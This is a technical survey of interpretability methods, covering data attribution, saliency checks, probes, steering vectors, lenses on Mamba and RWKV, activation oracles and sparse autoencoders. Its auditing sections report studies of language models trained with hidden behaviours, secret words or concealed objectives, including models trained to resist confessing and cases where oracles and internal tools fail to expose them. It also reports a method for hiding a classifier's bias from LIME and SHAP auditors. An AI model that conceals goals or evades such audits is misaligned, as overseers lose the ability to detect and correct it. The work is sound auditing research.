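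The saving relies on assuming that u and δ are statistically independent, which is not quite true. EK-FAC therefore uses the two small matrices only to find the main directions of curvature, and measures the amount of curvature along each direction from the gradients of individual examples. To apply H⁻¹, it rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each component by the curvature there plus a small constant, and rotates it back. Some Bayesian methods avoid the inverse by sampling nearby parameter values.

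This method needs the parameters, the training data, and layers that multiply by a weight matrix, which every design described so far has. It doesn't require attention. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tracks only MLP layers. Doing the same on a hybrid would be easy, but it would leave out the parameters of the attention and recurrent layers, where architectures differ most.

### Tracing language models to their training data

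In 2023 Anthropic researchers used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025 Ai2 released a much simpler tool, OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for long word-for-word matches with a model's output. Barez and colleagues treat this kind of text matching as a separate kind of attribution. It works on any architecture, but a match doesn't show that the matching text caused the output.

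Researchers have since used influence functions to study how particular abilities arise. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training data that produced them. It adapts EK-FAC to treat a head's query and key weights as one block, because the two are closely correlated. Influence functions are general, but this use of them applies only to networks with attention heads. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looks for the training data behind a model's grammatical generalisations, a question that applies to any architecture.

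Checking attributions takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its attributions. Without such checks, it is hard to know which method to trust. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several approaches and warns that any one of them may give an incomplete account of how data influenced a model. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, for example in a copyright dispute.

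### Tests with randomised networks

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, with over 95% training accuracy. In both cases, an explanation that depends on what the network learned should change substantially.

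Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

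Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so its maps of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But the signs of the attributions changed, and their rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. A person judging the maps by eye could easily have missed these changes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the randomisation test's results depend on the data. If an image contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The researchers built tasks in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these tasks. This is a good reason not to rank methods by the original test, but guided backpropagation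 is no more informative on the images where its maps did not depend on the weights.

### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, and those inputs often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. Their attack combines three models:

- A biased classifier makes decisions using only a sensitive attribute, such as race.
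- A harmless classifier ignores that attribute.
- A detector guesses whether an input is real or altered, and sends real inputs to the biased classifier and altered ones to the harmless one.

The system therefore discriminates against real people, but an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP mostly measures the harmless classifier. Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The standard versions of LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for classifiers that based their decisions purely on race or gender.

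Researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The attack relies on a detector that distinguishes altered inputs from real ones, so an auditor can make it harder by using more realistic alterations. An auditor with access to the model's internals could also look for the detector. The attack does not depend on the architecture, because the developer can wrap the detector around any classifier.

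### The impossibility theorems

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that increasing an input would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which *PNAS* published in 2024, proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the credit for an input depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
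- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the current value and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

A one-input example shows why the result holds. Suppose a lending model scores applicants by income x, the baseline is 0 and the applicant has x = 1. Model 1 outputs x. Model 2 rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls by 1 for each unit of income, so it also outputs 1 at x = 1. Any complete method must attribute 1 to income in both models, but a small increase in income would raise the applicant's score under Model 1 and lower it under Model 2. The theorem extends this to many inputs and to any pair of local behaviours.

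Across the possible models, any test based only on the attribution has a worst-case specificity of at most 1 minus its worst-case sensitivity. A test that detects at least 90% of the models that respond to an input can correctly rule out no more than 10% of those that don't, which is no better than guessing "yes" 90% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods work better on trained networks than in this worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used the methods to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but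 no method did well on images, where each input was a single pixel.

A better defence is that completeness was meant for dividing an output among its inputs, rather than for predicting how the output would change. If a customer asks why an insurance premium is £200 above the baseline, a complete method gives amounts that add up to £200. This is a reasonable way to divide the difference, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, but the amounts don't tell the customer how the premium would change if they drove less.

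To answer the customer's second question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to find out whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity, if the output can't change faster than the input. This method applies to any architecture, as does the theorem, whose conditions concern only the functions a network can represent.

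### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

If two architectures learn to use the same evidence, the image regions that matter to one should be informative to the other. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2023) tested this by using one network to select the important regions of an image and showing only those regions to other networks. EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network, classified 75.9% of the full images correctly. It scored 73.6% on regions selected with a larger convolutional network and 71.9% on regions selected with a vision transformer. Selecting the regions with Grad-CAM instead lowered its accuracy to 55.7% and 44.2%, respectively.

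The first pair of results suggests that useful regions transfer well between architectures. But a region can contain enough information for two networks to recognise an object even if they don't both normally rely on it. The results also include no comparison with random regions of the same size.

The better-performing selections came from an optimisation procedure, and newer work gives reason for caution about optimised explanations. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested such explanations on five convolutional networks and a vision transformer by applying them to a completely black image. When the optimisation was unconstrained, the networks still recognised the target class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, so the evidence had come from the explanation itself. Constraining the optimisation reduced this to 0.1% or less on all six networks.

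Nishankar and colleagues asked whether the methods that work best on one architecture also work best on another. They applied up to 13 methods to 1,000 images on each of eight networks and checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 61% of the time.

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
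|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the disagreement may come from size. The box is also a lenient target. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map lay inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from perfect to 0.51, and no method they tested this way scored above 0.60 on any network.

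Grad-CAM clearly fails on linear attention by both measures. It relies on a late layer whose activations indicate where things are in the image, and in EfficientViT-B2 those activations are spread much more evenly across locations. Occlusion and LIME don't use the network's internal layers, and they did about as well on this network as on the convolutional one, but they were far slower. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, while SmoothGrad took about 0.02 seconds and matched or beat it on seven of the eight networks.

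## Reading and steering hidden states

Researchers study what a network computes between its input and its output by working directly with its activations. The simplest methods need little more than a vector of these activations, which makes them good candidates for an unfamiliar architecture.

### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activation vector h at one layer, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

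p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 when the example has some property and close to 0 when it doesn't. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular through a series of studies, mostly from 2015 to 2018, that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

One way to choose w is to take the average activation for examples with the property and subtract the average for examples without it. Suppose two positive film reviews give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two negative ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so w = (3, 1). Setting b = −9 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The score w·h + b is then 1 and 9 for the positive reviews, and −4 and −6 for the negative ones.

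A steering vector uses the same kind of difference to change a network's behaviour while it runs:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite behaviour)

h ← h + cv

The multiplier c sets the strength, and a negative c reverses the direction. In the example, adding v = (3, 1) to the last negative review gives (4, 1), which the probe would classify as positive. The network's output changes only if its later layers use this direction. A probe can't show whether they do, because a layer can contain information that the network never uses.

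Reading and steering methods both assume that the network encodes a property linearly, as a direction in activation space. Neither requires the network to use attention or process language.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Each layer updates the residual stream by hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ), where Fₗ(hₗ) is the layer's output. After the last layer, the network normalises the final vector (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

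LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ)W

The result is a provisional guess at the next token from each layer. It can be wrong for uninteresting reasons. For example, if the later layers add roughly the same vector to every input, the logit lens leaves that vector out. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ, that brings the guess as close as possible to the network's final prediction:

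TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Lenses depend on the architecture more than probes do. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) say that lenses require residual blocks that normalise their input, so that the residual stream is a plain sum. Mamba, RWKV and almost all recent transformers have such blocks. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised after each addition, and it is unclear whether lenses suit that design.

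### Mamba and RWKV against transformers

In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (AAAI 2025), Paulo and colleagues tested these methods on recurrent networks. For steering, the most closely matched pair was a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer pretrained on the same data. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2, which was a looser match.

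They computed steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers that showed opposite behaviours, such as consenting or not consenting to developers making the model speak more informally. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so choosing a layer in advance would probably give smaller effects. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily as the steering multiplier changed.

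In a recurrent network, researchers can also steer the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of means on the state and added it there, which worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. This is probably because the network computes its state from its activations, so changing the residual stream already changes the state. The state also carries changes forward, so adding a "use French" vector once, just before the response, was enough to make RWKV write a story about dogs in French.

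Paulo and colleagues tested the lenses on Mamba, RWKV and Pythia models pretrained on the same data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves open. In every model, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. Mamba's perplexity was higher than the others' at the same relative depth, probably because Mamba uses one matrix to both embed and unembed tokens, so a lens on an early layer tends to return the input token. This is unrelated to recurrence, so a transformer that shared the two matrices could have the same problem.

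For the probing experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. All six probing methods trained this way averaged above 0.70 on Mamba. The difference-of-means probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM.

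Those averages cover eleven tasks with very different results. On Mamba, the same probe scored 0.98 for sentiment, 0.49 for modular addition and 0.52 for squaring. Mamba's answers to hard modular addition questions scored only 0.59 even with "Alice" in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find. But its answers on squaring scored 0.77, so the probe missed some knowledge there.

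### Reading the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues left reading predictions out of the recurrent state to future work. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, did this with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers earlier that year. It replaces the tuned lens's learned correction with an average gradient:

J = mean(∂Z/∂h)

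Here Z is the sum of the final-layer vectors at the current and later tokens. The product Jh estimates what h will contribute to the final layer, and the unembedding matrix turns that estimate into tokens. Z also has a gradient with respect to a recurrent state s, so a second matrix, the mean of ∂Z/∂s, maps s into the same space. A researcher can then add the two readings.

Wang and Reid tested whether the lens could recover concepts that a model needs but never outputs. For example, given the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern ...", they looked for "Seattle" as an intermediate step towards "Canada". Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the lens ranks the hidden concept closer to the top of the vocabulary. The table gives results for Mamba-2 on five of their six kinds of task.

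| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The state gave a better reading than the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On the Space Needle prompt, the lens on one layer's state ranked "Seattle" first from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. Someone who used only the residual-stream lens could have concluded that the model had dropped the concept.

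Wang and Reid also tried to replace one concept with another in both places at once. If a and b are unit vectors for the old and new concepts, their edit is

x ← x + |x·a|(b − a)

where x is the residual vector or the flattened state. It put the new concept among the five likeliest next tokens in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2. It succeeded in all 621 trials on Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. But the models often just named the new concept instead of using it. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, for instance, a question about the person's first name should produce "Isaac", and "Newton" is a failure. On questions of this kind, editing only Mamba-3's state gave the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing the state and residual stream together never did. In this case the two interventions interfered with each other, a worse outcome than the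 overlap that Paulo and colleagues saw.

The hybrid model, Nemotron, was harder to read than to steer. On its residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the plain logit lens on only one of the six kinds of task. Wang and Reid also didn't read the keys and values that Nemotron's attention layers store, which are part of the model's memory.

Wang and Reid had earlier applied the Jacobian lens to looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times, and found that looping changes where a researcher can read and edit concepts. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) is another study of steering in recurrent designs.

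### Memories that linear tools cannot read

A network can use a non-linear code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. Networks with a state of only 48 or 64 numbers repeated at least 95% of the sequences perfectly. The researchers could not find separate directions for different positions in these smaller networks, because the networks stored a symbol's position as a magnitude.

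A GRU updates its state h by the rule

h ← (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ u

where u is the new content, the gate z controls how much of it enters, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

Imagine a memory that holds a single number, with the symbols A = +1 and B = −1. The first symbol enters at full size and the second at a tenth:

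| Sequence | Memory |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 |
| B, A | −0.9 |
| B, B | −1.1 |

To repeat "A, B", which it stores as 0.9, the network first outputs A because the number is positive. It then subtracts 1 and outputs B because the remaining −0.1 is negative. A linear probe can read the first symbol from the sign, but it can't read the second. The second symbol is A at 1.1 and −0.9, and B at 0.9 and −1.1, so any single cut-off misclassifies at least one of these four values.

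Steering also has a problem, because raising the multiplier can produce a different effect instead of a stronger one. Adding 0.2 to the memory changes the second symbol from B to A, whatever the first one is. Adding 2 changes the first symbol from B to A instead.

Csordás and colleagues tested this account on the real networks by editing the final state so that the network would output a different symbol at a chosen position. The two linear edits swapped in part of the state from another sequence, using dimensions that the researchers had matched to single symbols or to neighbouring pairs. The magnitude edit added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled according to the position.

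| Accuracy by state size | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single symbols | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude edit | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

On the networks with 64 numbers, a more powerful multi-layer probe failed along with the linear one. A probe that removed each symbol before reading the next, as the network does, recovered the sequences almost perfectly.

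These networks are tiny and were trained on an artificial task, and the larger ones switched to linear codes. Storing order by magnitude also only lets a network retrieve items in sequence, which would seriously limit a language model. Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated networks use similar codes, but they didn't test Mamba or transformers. Linear tools recover a lot from trained Mamba models, so the counterexample gives little reason to doubt what a linear probe finds. But it is a good reason not to conclude that information is absent because a linear probe failed to find it, especially in a recurrent network with little room in its state.

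### Language models that describe activations

A probe can only detect a property that somebody thought to label. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, instead trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles.

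An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation vector v from the target. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at the placeholder changes as follows:

h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, then adds it. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, making yes/no classifications, and predicting the text before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

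The method needs access to the target's activations, and in its standard form the target must be a language model. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which one model explains another's activations, though models explain their own activations better. All four of their targets were transformers. The formula doesn't involve attention, so the method could probably be adapted to Mamba's residual stream. A recurrent state has a different size and shape, so researchers would first have to train a mapping from it to vectors the oracle can use.

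An oracle built from a copy of the target model may fail to reveal hidden information in the target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested models with a secret word and found that an oracle built on top of such a model rarely recovered that model's word. An auditor would therefore want to build the oracle from a version of the model that predates the hidden behaviour, but such a version may not exist.

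Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the target model, one to turn an activation h into a text z and the other to turn z back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. This method depends even more heavily on the target being a capable language model, because copies of it must both write and read the explanations.

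### Whether these descriptions help auditors

In an early test, Karvonen and colleagues asked oracles for a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracles were right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, then tried the published oracles on other safety-related tasks. About half of the answers in one test were vague or generic. An oracle can also seem to read a model's thoughts when it has only reconstructed the nearby text. To check for this, the researchers compared the oracle's classifications of identical stretches of text from problems with complete information and problems missing a key fact. The classifications matched in 53 of 54 cases. On a small test for sycophancy, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 and a linear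 probe had 0.77, but the researchers scored the probe on its own training data.

Better training has fixed some of this. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote questions that were harder to answer from nearby text and gave the oracle activations from several layers. On their benchmark, where chance is 0, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also found that accuracy can understate what an oracle detects. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was only 50% accurate because it tended to answer "No", but its relative confidence in "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.83. The earlier 0.60 was already an AUROC, so this doesn't explain it away. Even with extra training on a set of narrow, difficult tasks, oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

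*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of usefulness. It includes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measures how often an AI auditing agent identifies the behaviour with different tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in between 51.6% and 58.0% with its best tools, which were black-box tools that automatically tried many varied prompts.

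Activation oracles were among the best tools that used internals, and sometimes helped a lot. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without. But on the models trained hardest not to confess, tools that used internals made the agent slightly worse on average. The logit lens helped little anywhere. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead.

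Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results using natural language autoencoders on a single model with a hidden objective. Agents with this tool could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of its training data. The autoencoders' explanations contained some false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty, so the researchers put more trust in claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not include the root cause. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of the model's training data, but not agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because searching those already worked well.

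## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction means. An SAE doesn't need labelled examples, as a probe does, or a target model that understands language, as an activation oracle does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

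An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies the entries by their coefficients and adds them up to give a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, usually called features. There are often 16 to 64 times as many features as numbers in h.

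Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the rows of E are (1, −0.75), (−1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25), and b and c are zero, the activation (2.6, 0.8) gives the coefficients 2, 0 and 1. The decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which reconstructs the activation exactly using two of the three entries.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

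‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. In the example, the coefficients add up to 3. The same activation also equals 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), but those coefficients add up to 3.4, so the loss is slightly lower for the first version.

An SAE could halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every entry, so researchers normally fix the entries at length one. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If an activation is exactly twice one entry and λ is 0.1, the coefficient that minimises the loss is 1.95 instead of 2. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

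To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

A property can be present even when its feature is inactive. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay off for "short" because a separate "short" feature has absorbed part of the S direction. Some features never activate, and according to Barez and colleagues, these dead features can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE.

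### What the method needs from a network

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that established the method, states that it "requires only unlabelled model activations". People call SAEs architecture-agnostic because nothing in the encoder, decoder or loss is specific to attention or even to language. Training one takes a moderate amount of compute. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained each SAE on a single layer of a language model in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card.

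The method works on images. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Both the researchers and 16 non-experts judged the features more interpretable than single neurons. Some features detected curves at particular angles, as units in convolutional networks do.

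An ordinary SAE also works on the residual stream of a Mamba model, and *Towards Universality* (2024) used SAEs to compare Mamba's features with a transformer's. But researchers often have to train their own SAEs for Mamba. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a published SAE for a small Pythia model but found no robust public one for the middle layers of Mamba-130m. The SAE trained for Mamba had 12,288 entries and the Pythia one had 32,768, which makes differences between the two harder to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, most of the evidence about which SAE designs work best comes from the Llama and Gemma transformer families.

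Researchers must also choose which activations to read, which the label "architecture-agnostic" leaves out. An SAE on the residual stream decomposes everything that the layers have added so far, while one on an MLP's output decomposes only that module's contribution. Neither explains how the MLP turned its input into its output, but a related tool called a transcoder addresses that question. In a recurrent network, the state can also hold concepts that are missing from the residual stream, such as "Seattle" in Wang and Reid's Space Needle example. An ordinary SAE can read the state matrix only as one long list of numbers.

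### A dictionary for matrix-shaped memory

The matrix βvkᵀ that Gated DeltaNet writes at each token has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of one vector. With v = (2, 1), k = (1, 3) and β = 1, its rows are (2, 6) and (1, 3). An SAE trained on flattened states would treat this matrix as the list (2, 6, 1, 3), but it could just as easily learn the entry (2, 6, 1, 0), which no single write can produce.

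Jack Young's *WriteSAE* gives every dictionary entry the form abᵀ, so that it has the same shape as a write. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this also cuts each entry from 16,384 numbers to 256. Young trained a separate top-k dictionary for each memory (one per head in each layer), using states from 5,000 text passages. At the main head studied, only 316 of the 2,048 entries were active on held-out text.

Because an entry has the same shape as the model's own write, researchers can test it directly. At a position where the entry is active, they replace the write with the entry, scaled by its coefficient, and let the model continue. Young compared this with deleting the write and with inserting a random entry of the same strength. The table gives the median KL divergence, which measures how far the model's final predictions moved from the original ones.

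| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The learned entry did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. On Mamba-2, for which Young used diagonal entries, the figure was 88.1% of 2,500 positions. But beating deletion is a modest standard, and in layers 1 and 17 the learned entry lowered the median divergence by less than a third compared with deletion.

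The special shape also mattered less during training than one might expect. Young trained an ordinary SAE on flattened states and converted each entry to the nearest rank-one matrix only when replacing a write. This did as well as WriteSAE on Gated DeltaNet (91.4% against 91.3%). WriteSAE did better on Mamba-2 (82.9% against 76.3%), and both methods were close to chance on RWKV-7.

Young also derived a formula for how an entry affects the model's output. Suppose someone adds εabᵀ to the state. By the time a later token reads it, the forget gates α have shrunk it by their product G. The query q then retrieves εG(b·q)a, and if u is the unembedding vector of some token, that token's score changes by about

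εG(b·q)(a·u)

With ε = 1, ten gates of 0.9, b·q = 2 and a·u = 0.5, the predicted change is about 0.35. The formula leaves out the delta rule's erasures, so it works best when later keys are nearly at right angles to b. For eight entries at the main head, it explained a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects.

The formula was less exact when Young used it to choose what to write to promote a given token. It predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16. Writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength, made tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in every continuation, up from a third. Across all four kinds of target token, the share of continuations containing the target rose only from 8.3% to 25%.

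Several of these results did not carry over to other models:

- On the larger Qwen3.5-4B, learned entries beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The SAE had reconstructed this model's state more accurately than the smaller model's, so good reconstruction did not produce entries that could replace writes.
- On both Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula predicted effects slightly worse than a constant guess at the average would have.
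- On Mamba-2, the edits that promoted tokens had no effect in 3,600 trials.
- When Young retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the entries recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Someone who adapts WriteSAE to another recurrent layer therefore has to repeat the replacement test there, and can't rely on a low reconstruction error.

### Diffusion language models

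Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream of a transformer-based diffusion language model, but the model processes the same text many times, with different tokens masked. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

To collect activations, Wang and colleagues masked a random share of the tokens in a passage and ran the model once. They trained one SAE on the masked positions and another on the unmasked ones, because the model has to predict the masked tokens but is given the others as input. To steer an ordinary language model, a researcher adds a feature's direction as the model generates each token. Wang and colleagues instead added it at all 30 denoising passes, to every position in Dream and only to the masked positions in LLaDA.

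They measured reconstruction by the explained variance, 1 − mean(‖h − ĥ‖²)/mean(‖h‖²), which can be high even when the SAE captures no differences between inputs. For example, if an activation is a single number with a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, an SAE that always outputs 10 scores 0.99. It would score 0 on the more common version, which divides the error by the variation around the mean.

Their other test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the change in its prediction loss. Imperfect reconstructions usually raise the loss, but in early layers of Dream, SAEs with few active features lowered it. Wang and colleagues present this as a favourable result, but an exact copy of the activations would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss also shows that the reconstruction is inexact.

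The score for each steering intervention was how much it strengthened the intended concept, plus 0.3 times the proportional fall in perplexity, so edits that made the text less fluent lost points.

| Steering score by layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream, SAE from masked positions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
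| Dream, SAE from unmasked positions | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Dream was easier to steer than Qwen in most layers, especially the last. This may be due to how the models generate text rather than to the features themselves. Dream received the intervention at every pass and could revise the whole text around it, while Qwen could not change a token after producing it.

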